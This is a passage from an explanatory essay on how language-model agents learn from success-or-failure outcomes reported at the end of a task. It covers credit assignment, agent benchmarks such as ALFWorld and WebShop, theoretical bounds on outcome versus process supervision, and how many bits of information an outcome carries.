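# How language-model agents learn when success or failure is reported only at the end of a task

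## Episodes, outcomes and the forms guidance can take

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model take actions as well as answer questions. The program gives the model a task and a description of its surroundings. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle may repeat dozens of times before the task ends. Developers build such agents to repair software, shop on websites and operate everyday applications.

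For many of these tasks, nobody can say which command is right at each step, but a check at the end shows whether the agent completed the task. Learning from outcomes means using the result of that check to improve the agent's later behaviour. The check gives little information, usually just a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, however long the attempt was.

### A failed episode

The following attempt is fictional, but its commands and replies follow the format of the text simulation of household chores in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The agent stands in a kitchen and must put a clean mug on the shelf. It receives a list of the places it can go: six cabinets, four drawers, two countertops, a fridge, a microwave, a sink and the shelf. After each command it gets a one-sentence reply, such as a list of what is in an open drawer, or "Nothing happens" if the command failed.

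The agent opens the four drawers and finds cutlery. It looks over both countertops. It opens cabinets 1 and 2, walks up to cabinet 3, finds it closed, and walks away. It goes back to the drawers. It tries three times to open the fridge from across the room, and nothing happens, so it walks over and opens it. It opens cabinets 4 and 5 and checks the countertops again. It has now reached the limit of 30 actions, so the program stops the attempt and returns a single result, failure.

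An *episode* is one whole attempt. It starts when the room is reset and ends at the step limit, or earlier if the agent succeeds or fails in a way that cannot be undone. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and everything the environment returned. The *outcome* is the single result at the end, here 0. The *verifier* is whatever produces the outcome. In the kitchen, it is code that compares the final state of the room with the goal. For a programming task, it may be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Where no program can do the checking, another model may act as judge.

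An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The probability of action a after the history h is written π(a | h), where h is everything the agent has seen and done so far. A language model writes a command as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of the command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the model samples its commands, a second run of the same policy on the same task will probably go differently. Each trajectory sampled from the current policy is a *rollout*, and training methods usually sample several for each task.

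Starting the policy from a large language model matters a good deal. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train a much smaller text agent with a reward for completing the goal, and it made almost no progress. They estimated the probability of producing a valid ten-token command by chance at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An agent that never succeeds never receives a reward of 1, so it has nothing to learn from. A modern language model already writes sensible commands, so some of its episodes succeed from the start.

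### Why the outcome does not locate the mistake

The final score of 0 is consistent with several explanations of why the agent failed in the kitchen. The mug may have been in cabinet 3, which the agent left closed. It may have been in the microwave, which the agent would have checked if it had not used four actions on drawers it had already searched and three on a fridge it could not reach. The agent may have made its mistake at the start, by searching drawers when mugs are more likely to be in cabinets. Or it may have made no serious error and run out of time during a reasonable search.

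Working out which actions in a trajectory caused its outcome is called *credit assignment*. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) define the probability of eventual success from any given history. If we knew this probability at every point, we could assign credit to each action by subtracting the probability before it from the probability after it. For example, if the agent had a 50% chance of success while it stood at cabinet 3 and a 30% chance once it had walked away, walking away lowered its chance of success by 20 percentage points.

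Nobody observes those probabilities, but one can estimate them by restoring the room to an earlier moment, trying several actions there, and continuing from each to the end of the episode several times. Liu and colleagues did this at selected points as a diagnostic test. For the kitchen episode, trying four alternatives at each of 30 points, with eight continuations apiece, would take 960 further runs to explain a single failure. The procedure also requires resetting the environment to the middle of an episode, which a simulator allows but a live website mostly doesn't.

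An episode of thirty short actions is a mild case. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, reports that agents in training usually take 10 to more than 100 turns, and that their trajectories routinely exceed 100,000 tokens. Zhang notes that if a training method applies one penalty to the whole trajectory, it penalises a wrong call at turn 3 no more than the dozens of sound actions after it. Similarly, a single reward for success also credits useless actions. If the agent had found the mug in cabinet 5, its pointless second visit to the drawers would have shared in the credit.

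### One number and a long record

After an episode, there is the outcome to learn from, which is one number, and the trajectory, which may run to thousands of words and considerably narrows the possible explanations for the outcome. The kitchen trajectory shows that the drawers, the countertops, the fridge and four of the cabinets held no mug, that the agent never opened cabinet 3, and that the fridge command works only from beside the fridge. It does not show where the mug was, because the agent never saw it, so even a perfect reader could only produce a short list of places to try.

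Methods differ in how much of the record they use. At one end, some train on outcomes alone, for instance with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout against other rollouts of the same task. Every action in the rollout gets the same score, and no step of the procedure interprets the observations. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes the environment's replies from the update, so that training changes only the probabilities of the agent's own words. The replies still matter as context for those words, but no step marks the sentence about cabinet 3 as important.

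Guidance can also take the form of a *reflection*, a text the model writes after a finished attempt to explain what happened and what to do differently, as in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). A reflection can draw on everything in the trajectory, but its explanation can still be wrong, since the outcome confirms only that the attempt failed and not why.

### Where guidance can be kept

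Whatever an agent gains from a failure has to be stored somewhere, and there are three places for it.

The simplest form of guidance is text for the next attempt at the same task. In the kitchen, it might list the places already searched and recommend cabinet 3, cabinet 6 and the microwave. This helps a lot if the room resets with every object where it was, but it would be useless or harmful in a different kitchen.

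A *lesson memory* is a store of advice or past trajectories that the agent searches when a new task begins. It should hold the more general lessons, such as "open a closed container before moving on". These are harder to get right, since one failure in one kitchen is weak evidence for a rule about all kitchens. A bad entry can also do damage for a long time. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from language feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that poor memories propagate mistakes and that outdated ones mislead when conditions change.

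The third place is the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its policy. Training adjusts them to make actions from better rollouts more probable and actions from worse ones less probable. The lesson then doesn't have to be retrieved or fitted into the prompt, but nobody can read or delete it as they could a line of text. Training also requires access to the weights and many episodes.

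Tayal and colleagues sort methods by how long the effect lasts. Text supplied while the model runs affects a single episode unless it is stored in memory for later ones, whereas a change to the weights affects all later interactions. A developer can combine the two by collecting written feedback first and then training the model on it.

### The test environments

Most experiments on these methods use a few simulated tasks. The tasks differ in what counts as success, and several also give partial scores, which can make an agent look much better than its success rate does.

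**ALFWorld** has six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Its usual test set contains 134 tasks in rooms that don't appear in the training tasks. An agent succeeds if it gets the room into the goal state before the step limit, which was 50 actions in Shridhar and colleagues' experiments and 30 in Shinn and colleagues'. Agents can also receive a partial score, which is the share of goal conditions met. For example, an agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop when the task asks for a hot one scores one third.

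**WebShop** is an imitation shopping site with 1.18 million real products, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built from Amazon listings. The agent reads a customer's request, searches, clicks through pages and ends the episode by pressing "Buy". The environment then computes a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

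Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as a success. One request in the paper is for waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for less than 90 dollars. A pair that is right except for the colour earns 0.75 and fails. The average reward can therefore be much higher than the success rate. The best agent in the original paper averaged 62.4 points out of 100 but succeeded on 28.7% of requests, and human experts averaged 82.1 points with 59.6% success.

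**MiniWoB** and its extension MiniWoB++ consist of small web pages, each with one short task. The tasks include clicking buttons, logging in, copying and pasting text, and booking flights (*LifeMem*, 2026). Most return +1 for success or −1 for failure at the end. Some can give partial rewards, but *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), which introduced MiniWoB++, switched these off and counted only episodes that earned +1 as successes.

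**AppWorld** simulates a person's digital life. *ProST* (2025) reports nine applications, including versions of Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with 457 functions the agent can call, about 100 simulated users and 750 tasks. The agent writes and runs Python code, looks at the output and continues. A task succeeds only if the agent's answer and the final state of the applications pass every check. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts a task as failed if the agent does not declare itself finished within the turn limit.

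An AppWorld episode can be given a partial score equal to the fraction of checks it passes, but researchers disagree about whether to train on this score. Both *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) use the fraction as the training reward and complete success as the test. Pu and colleagues use complete success for training as well as testing, because partial credit can reward an approach that is wrong overall. An episode that passes five of six checks therefore earns a reward of 0.83 in some training runs and 0 in others.

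**SWE-bench Verified** contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, screened by software developers (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The agent gets the project's code and the text of the bug report or request, and edits the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail until the problem is correctly fixed. The others already pass, and are there to check that the edit hasn't broken the rest of the program. The agent succeeds only if every test passes, and official scoring gives no partial credit. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this set. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training.

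A partial score applies to the whole episode, whereas a *process reward* scores an individual step. The agent receives the 0.75 for the sneakers once, after the purchase, so the score doesn't show whether the agent searched badly, chose the wrong product or forgot to select a colour.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical proofs can establish how many episodes a learner needs when it gets one score per episode, and under what conditions it cannot learn the task. These proofs depend on stated assumptions that a real agent may not meet.

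Experiments that keep the model's weights fixed can test whether a reflection or a stored lesson improves the next attempt. They need to include a *memory-free retry*, in which the agent repeats the task with no text from earlier failures, because an agent that samples its actions will sometimes succeed on a second try without that text. Training experiments can test whether changing the weights raises success on tasks outside the training set. When a new method also uses more rollouts or a different reward, it is hard to tell which change produced the gain.

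Researchers have to read the recorded trajectories to check some things that success rates don't show, such as whether a reflection identified the real mistake or whether the verifier was right to return a 0. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the agent may not act on it. Reports from agents in commercial use give some evidence of whether any improvement carries over to real users, whose requests come without a goal state for a program to check. Without a comparison group, these reports cannot show what caused the improvement.

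## What theory proves about learning from one score per episode

Theorists study this problem in a simplified form. Each episode has exactly H steps, where H is called the *horizon*. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. Each state-action pair has a reward r(s, a), a number for how good the action is in that state. The learner never sees these rewards. It sees the trajectory of states and actions and, at the end, one score that depends on the hidden rewards.

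The learner may work *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, or *online*, by running its own episodes and deciding what to try next. In both cases, researchers ask how many trajectories it needs before its policy comes within a chosen error ε of the best one. They usually compare learning from the final score alone, called *outcome supervision*, with learning from the rewards for all H steps, called *process supervision*.

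### Scores that add and scores that multiply

What theory proves depends heavily on how the step rewards combine into the score. A *summed* score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. An *all-success* score is the product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1, so it is 1 only if every step was right.

Suppose an agent gets 19 of 20 steps right. Its summed score is 19, but its all-success score is 0, the same as if it had got every step wrong. Correcting one wrong action always raises the summed score by 1, whereas it changes the all-success score only if the other 19 steps were all right.

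Ordinary agent tasks fit neither model exactly. The verifier for a household task returns 0 or 1, as in the all-success case, but an agent can still succeed after a wasted step, such as opening an empty drawer. AppWorld's partial score is a sum over checks on the final result, not over steps.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

If an episode's score is the sum of hidden rewards for each step, a learner can work out those rewards by solving equations. Say one episode uses action A twice and action B once and scores 1.1, and another uses A once and B twice and scores 1.6. Then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.7. Real scores are noisy, so Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use least squares to find the step rewards whose totals come closest to the observed scores over many episodes.

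They measure success by *regret*, which is the reward the agent loses while it is still learning. If V* is the expected total under the best policy and V_k is the expected total under the policy the agent used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

If an agent never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Efroni and colleagues prove that their algorithms' regret grows no faster than √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 therefore multiplies the bound on total regret by 10 and divides the bound on average regret per episode by 10. Theorists call growth slower than K *sublinear*, and it means that the average regret per episode goes to zero.

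The proof assumes finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), and a score equal to the sum of the step rewards. When the learner must also discover how the environment responds to its actions, the bound on regret over K episodes of H steps is of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K. Average regret per episode therefore falls as K grows, but the bound is of little use for estimating how many episodes a learner needs. With 100 states, 10 actions and 30 steps, and ignoring constants, it drops below the largest possible regret only after about 3 trillion episodes. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

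Efroni and colleagues also consider a simpler approach, which skips the step rewards and adjusts the probabilities of all the actions in a trajectory according to its total reward. Common methods for training language models on outcomes work roughly this way. They warn that this approach may need exponentially many episodes in H when good trajectories are hard to find.

### Success-or-failure labels

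Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, prove a similar result for a learner that gets only a 1 or a 0. They assume that the probability of a 1 follows a logistic curve,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, and the learner has to find the weights. The regret, now counted in lost successes, again grows as the square root of the number of episodes. The basic algorithm may be too slow to run, because the best policy can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. A faster version needs a further assumption about how easily the agent can explore, and its regret grows somewhat faster.

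Assuming a logistic curve is optimistic because every improvement in z then raises the success rate a little, so partial progress affects the outcomes. If the score instead requires every step to be right, an agent that improves from 5 right steps to 15 still gets 0.

Even with the logistic curve, binary labels can carry very little information. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Raising z from 0 to 1 takes the success rate from 50% to 73%, but raising it from −10 to −9 takes it from 0.005% to 0.012%, and a learner would need a huge number of episodes to detect the difference. Chatterji and colleagues' bound includes a constant that measures this flatness and can grow exponentially with the size of the weights.

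Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, show that the exponential factor is unavoidable in their version of the problem. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments and give the learner one label per segment, so m = 1 is the usual single outcome and m = H is feedback at every step. If r_max is the largest possible step reward, their upper bound on regret contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), and they prove a lower bound with almost the same exponent. For H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion with one label per episode and 3.5 with twenty. In their simulation with those values, nine states and 30,000 episodes, regret rose very sharply as the number of labels per episode fell from twenty to one.

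With summed scores, however, extra segments hardly help. Du and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that do not depend on the number of segments, m, apart from logarithmic factors. More segments give more observations, but the two effects cancel because each observation covers fewer steps and so contributes less to an estimate of the episode's total.

Du and colleagues' lower bound for binary labels measures regret in hidden reward, not in successes. In the example behind their proof, good and bad actions both lead to a label of 1 almost every time when the episode is long. The learner cannot tell them apart, but choosing the bad ones would lose very few successes. The opposite case matters more for agents, because an agent that fails almost every time gets hardly any sign that an action brought it closer to success.

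### When one total is nearly as good as H step rewards

Offline learning is also difficult because the recorded trajectories came from an old policy, while the goal is to judge a new one that behaves differently. Theorists describe this mismatch with a *coverage* ratio, which is how many times more often the new policy does something than the old policy did.

The coverage ratio depends on whether it compares individual choices or whole trajectories. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always makes one particular choice at each step. Each of those choices appears in half of the old trajectories, so the *state-action coverage* ratio is 2. But the complete sequence of 20 choices appears on average in only one of every 2²⁰ old trajectories, so the *trajectory coverage* ratio is about a million.

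Since an outcome belongs to a whole trajectory, one might expect the million to be the number that matters. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that for summed scores it is the 2. They split the recorded data in half. On the first half they fit step rewards by least squares, as in the example with A and B. They then use the fitted rewards to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and hand the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. With n trajectories and a state-action coverage ratio C, the procedure adds an error of order

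H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

times a term that grows slowly with the number of reward functions the learner considers. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder than process supervision up to a polynomial factor in H, meaning a factor like H or H³ and not one like 2^H. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome-trained systems do worse in practice, the algorithms are probably at fault and not a lack of information in the outcomes.

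That conclusion seems too strong for language-model agents. The proof requires that the score be the sum of the true step rewards and that those rewards be among the candidates. The result also helps only if different trajectories pass through the same states. A language model's next action can depend on everything in its history, and if the state is the whole history, the last state and action identify the entire trajectory. State-action coverage is then as bad as trajectory coverage, and the figure is a million again. The result applies to an agent only to the extent that a short summary of the situation, such as which cabinets are still closed, determines how good an action is.

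*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to learners that run their own episodes. It uses *coverability*, the coverage ratio under the best possible choice of data, which depends on the environment and the policies under consideration rather than on any particular dataset. The paper's algorithm needs on the order of C_cov·H³/ε² episodes, where C_cov is the coverability, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. This is about H times as many episodes as a standard algorithm needs with step rewards.

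The algorithm has to estimate the step rewards and the value of future states together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that first fits the rewards and then explores using that fit can get stuck, because a wrong reward estimate keeps it away from the episodes that would correct the estimate. In the worst case, the learner never recovers. Their joint method avoids this, but it requires solving an optimisation problem that they describe as computationally inefficient.

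They also prove that this near-equivalence has limits. They construct a family of two-step tasks in which the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to its actions, but the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. On the order of d²/ε² episodes are enough with step rewards, while any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d. Long episodes can't explain this gap, since each task has only two steps. The learner with step rewards can use the simple form of the reward function to manage without good coverage. Adding the two rewards together destroys that form and makes the problem as hard as finding the peak of a function that is flat almost everywhere.

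### The price of a summed score

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how many trajectories are needed to learn from summed scores, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total over H steps lies between 0 and H. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories, where C is the state-action coverage ratio, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² when C is a constant.

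The lower bound comes from a very simple task in which the agent passes through H states in a fixed order and chooses between two actions in each. One action is worth (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, so the better action is worth Δ more. The learner has to identify the better action in every state from recorded trajectories that contain random choices. Each trajectory ends with a score of either H or 0. The probability of scoring H is the sum of the trajectory's action values divided by H, so the average score equals that sum.

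With H = 20 steps and a target error of ε = 1, an agent that chooses wrongly at every step loses 20Δ, which reaches the target error when Δ = 0.05. Choosing the better action at one step then adds 0.05 to the expected total and raises the probability of the high score by 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by 0.0025 takes roughly 1/0.0025² = 160,000 tosses, which equals H⁴/ε². The same trajectories can be used to compare actions at all 20 steps, because each one contains a choice at every step.

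Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² for learning from step rewards. Learning from a single score adds a factor of H, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by 16 instead of 8. They attribute the difference to combining H rewards into one number, since their task involves no exploration and no uncertainty about how the environment responds. The powers of H are not directly comparable between papers, because Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1.

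Ren and Xie's example also shows that a polynomial number of trajectories can be enough even when each gets only a binary label, high or low. This is because each good choice raises the chance of a high result whether or not the other choices were good. Ren and Xie prove a similar bound for a learner that sees only which of two trajectories a judge prefers.

### The all-success case with 20 steps

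Ren and Xie then keep the fixed sequence of states and the two actions but change the score. Exactly one action is right at each step, and the score is 1 if all H actions are right and 0 otherwise. As with a combination lock, a learner that scores 0 can't tell how many of its actions were right.

With two possible actions at each of H = 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and only one is right. If the actions in the recorded trajectories are chosen at random, each trajectory has about a one in a million chance of scoring 1, and the chance of at least one success in 100,000 trajectories is about 9%. Until one succeeds, the learner has only zeros. Each zero rules out a single sequence, which is far less than one bit of information, and a trajectory with 19 right actions gets the same zero as a trajectory with none.

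The formal result is that for any learner with n trajectories, there is a lock on which its expected shortfall from a perfect success rate is at least

¼ × (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

The proof compares two locks with different combinations. They produce identical data unless a trajectory hits one of the two combinations, which has probability at most 2n/2^H for n trajectories of H steps. When the data are identical, the learner can't tell which lock it has, and a policy that suits one lock fails on the other at least half the time. To get the shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for the 20-step lock and about 268 million for a 30-step lock.

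With step rewards, a learner could work out the combination from a single trajectory. The rewards would show which of the 20 actions were right, and since each step has only two choices, the learner could correct the rest. With only a noiseless count of the right actions, an online learner could still find the combination within 21 episodes by changing one action at a time and seeing whether the count went up or down. But if the score shows only whether all 20 actions were right, choosing its own episodes helps the learner little. It can avoid repeating a sequence, but it will still try about half a million on average.

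The state-action coverage ratio in this task is 2, the same as in the summed version, so good coverage is not enough to make learning from an all-success score efficient. Ren and Xie explain the difference with a coefficient that is larger when differences between step rewards are harder to detect in the final score. If two possible combinations differ in one digit, every trajectory's summed score depends on which combination is right, but only 2 of the 1,048,576 trajectories get a different all-success score. The coefficient is therefore at least 524,288 for the 20-step lock. Ren and Xie prove that a polynomial number of trajectories is enough when this coefficient and a second, related one are small, provided the learner knows the rule for combining step rewards and the rule has a suitable form. They do not fully characterise which practically useful scores qualify.

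### How agents differ from the worst case

A lower bound of this kind means that some task is hard for every learner, but typical tasks may be easier. Language-model agents differ from the learner in the lock example, most importantly in that they don't start by choosing at random.

The table gives the average number of attempts before the first success for agents with different chances of taking the right action at each step. It assumes that every step must be right and that the steps are independent.

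| Chance of the right action | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |
| 70% | 1,253 | about 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 90% | 8 | about 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A model that picks the right action 90% of the time at each step opens the 20-step lock in about eight attempts on average, so it soon has successes to learn from. With 100 steps, the same model needs about 38,000 attempts on average, so it rarely has a success to learn from.

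*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer and every prompt has one correct response. It proves that if the model already gives the correct response with probability α, the number of outcomes it needs to become reliable grows roughly as 1/α. If α is no better than chance, the number can be exponential in the length of the response. In the paper's simulation, when the correct response started with a probability near zero, training on outcomes left that probability unchanged, while rewards for each token raised it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that the starting model's coverage of good responses sets a minimum on how many responses any algorithm in its framework must sample.

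Developers can also choose tasks of the right difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which training on outcomes worked best on problems that the model solved sometimes but not reliably. In *h1* (2025), the model trains first on short tasks and then on progressively longer ones. In the paper's simplified mathematical model of such tasks, training directly on the full length needs batches that grow exponentially with H, whereas the gradual approach needs only a polynomial number of samples. In the lock example, a learner that could practise on the first digit, then the first two, and so on, would find the whole combination in 20 episodes. However, this requires a verifier for every shorter task, and *h1* proves that in its mathematical model such a sequence is equivalent to having rewards at each step.

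Many real mistakes are also recoverable. Suppose a wrong action on the lock only wastes a turn, and the agent has 30 turns to make 20 right choices. Random guessing then succeeds 4.9% of the time instead of once in a million attempts. In household tasks, an agent that opens the wrong drawer can often go on to the next one, but a wrong purchase in WebShop is final.

Finally, the environment in these lower-bound examples gives the learner no clues. The state in the lock is only a step number, so the record of a failed attempt contains only the actions. The agent in the kitchen can tell from the reply "Nothing happens" that a command failed, long before the outcome arrives. The exponential bounds therefore don't apply to a model that can understand such replies, although they still apply where the replies don't reveal the mistake.

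## How much information a success or failure carries

A zero from the 20-step lock rules out only one of about a million possible sequences. Information theory gives a way to calculate how little information that provides, and the same calculation works for any task whose outcome is 1 or 0.

### Measuring an outcome in bits

One bit can distinguish two equally likely possibilities, and three bits can distinguish eight, since 2³ = 8. Learning that a one-in-eight event happened therefore gives us 3 bits. In general, learning that an event with probability p happened gives us log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer events give more.

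An agent that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. A success gives −log₂ p bits and a failure gives −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information per episode, called the *binary entropy*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
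| 5% | 4.3 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits, but the agent needs about 100 episodes to get one. The other 99 episodes carry only 1.4 bits in total, so all 100 yield about 8 bits, compared with 100 bits at a 50% success rate. The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also averages only 0.08 bits per episode, which is a problem for developers trying to remove the last few failures.

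The entropy of the outcome limits how much a learner can find out from it. The learner may find out less. If a verifier ignored the agent and tossed a fair coin, each outcome would have an entropy of 1 bit but would carry no information about the task. *STRIDE* (2026) states formally that the information a reward gives about the correct reasoning cannot exceed the entropy of the reward.

The ceiling of one bit per episode can also be far higher than the information a learner actually gets. Identifying the combination of the 20-step lock takes 20 bits, so the ceiling implies a minimum of 20 episodes. A learner needs about half a million on average, because no sequence it could try has close to a 50% chance of success.

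### Bits per token and per unit of compute

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from outcomes and from pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and every token gives it a right answer. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one gives up to about 16 bits of information. Tokens give less information as the model gets better at predicting them, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

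A model trained on outcomes must generate a whole attempt before it learns anything from the verifier. Ord estimates that an attempt at a hard mathematics problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, the estimate is a million tokens per attempt, or less than one bit per million tokens. On these figures, pretraining provides on the order of a million times as much information per token.

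The million-token figure is Ord's guess, based on an evaluation that allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. Shorter attempts would shrink the ratio proportionally, but it would still be in the tens of thousands for the mathematics problems.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the comparison into two factors:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

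Compute is the amount of calculation that training uses, and a sample here is one episode. Ord focuses mostly on the number of samples per unit of compute, which falls as episodes get longer. Patel adds that the information per sample is also very small when the agent rarely succeeds.

Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing the model that token gives it 16.6 bits of information. Telling it only whether its own guess was right gives it 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less, even though both samples are one token long. Patel also expects each tenfold rise in the success rate to take roughly the same amount of compute. If so, a model trained from scratch will spend most of its training at success rates where outcomes carry almost no information.

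### Few bits about the right objective

Training on outcomes often raises success rates quickly, even though these estimates make it look unpromising. Ord suggests this is because the gains are narrow. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once, whereas training on outcomes improves a model on the kinds of tasks it practises, and Ord expects smaller gains elsewhere. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, is more optimistic. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he said that this kind of training already generalises to some extent in practice. Neither gives measurements.

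Millidge hypothesizes a different explanation for the fast gains. Most of the many bits supplied by pretraining concern the exact wording of text, which hardly affects whether an agent completes a task, whereas the outcome supplies at most one bit, about what the developer wants. According to 张's Chinese news report *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge applied the argument in the same discussion to training on worked examples, where the model has to match every token of the example's reasoning and the unimportant tokens drown out the important ones. Ord similarly concedes that much of the text on the internet is of little value to learn from.

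If Millidge is right, training on outcomes works well when the model can almost do the task already, because a few bits can then specify the change it needs. A model could not learn a language from scratch this way. This would explain why developers first train models on material that resembles the target tasks, a stage called mid-training. Millidge says mid-training brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state.

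张 also reports a remark by Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%. One possible reason is that each improvement, up to a success rate of 50%, makes the following episodes more informative. By the entropy formula, an outcome carries 0.045 bits at a success rate of 0.5% and 1 bit at 50%.

Two sets of experiments provide evidence about how few bits are enough. Both use *LoRA*, a technique that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the outcomes contained at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, learned as well as a model in which training could change every weight. This result fits the low estimate, but it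 is a weak test because 3 million parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of 16 bits each, which can store at most 208 bits. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made three passes through 7,500 school-level word problems, attempting each problem four times per pass. Its score rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters on worked solutions raised the score to only 83%.

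The gain may be smaller than it looks, because a second set of results in the same paper gives the untrained model 88% on these problems. The results on six mathematics tests, after training on harder problems, are more convincing. Training just 13 parameters (208 bits) raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters, which raised it to 55.2%.

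Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of learning from outcomes much as Millidge does. Over many attempts, helpful features occur more often in successes, while irrelevant ones vary at random and cancel out. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn them all. They also call this a hypothesis, and their comparison can't test it on its own, because the model trained on its own attempts in one case and on solutions it had not written in the other. The source of the text may account for some of the difference.

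The result also depends on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. That would fit Millidge's account, but it would also make 208 bits a poor guide to how much information an agent needs to learn an unfamiliar task.

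### Equal information, unequal gains

Training can change the behaviour of two models by very different amounts even when their outcomes start with the same entropy. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained versions of the open OLMo models saved at different points in their development. Before this training, two of the versions each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, so an outcome carried about 0.22 bits. After the same training on correct outcomes, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

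Mao and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a random draw, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. One version of the model, taken from early in mid-training, still improved from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 percentage points, and four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Their explanation is that the prompt already leads the model to produce some useful behaviour, which random rewards sometimes strengthen by chance. They accept that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers the model could already find.

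Of the twelve mid-training versions tested, that one gained the most, with an average of 26.8 points. Only two others gained more than 10, and the worst result was an average loss of 11.8. A version from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points from correct outcomes but only 4.3 from random rewards. Information about correctness therefore matters a great deal, but the number of bits does not predict the size of the gain. A random reward can push a capable model towards something it already does, and a correct reward may do little for a model that lacks the skill.

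### What the environment's replies add

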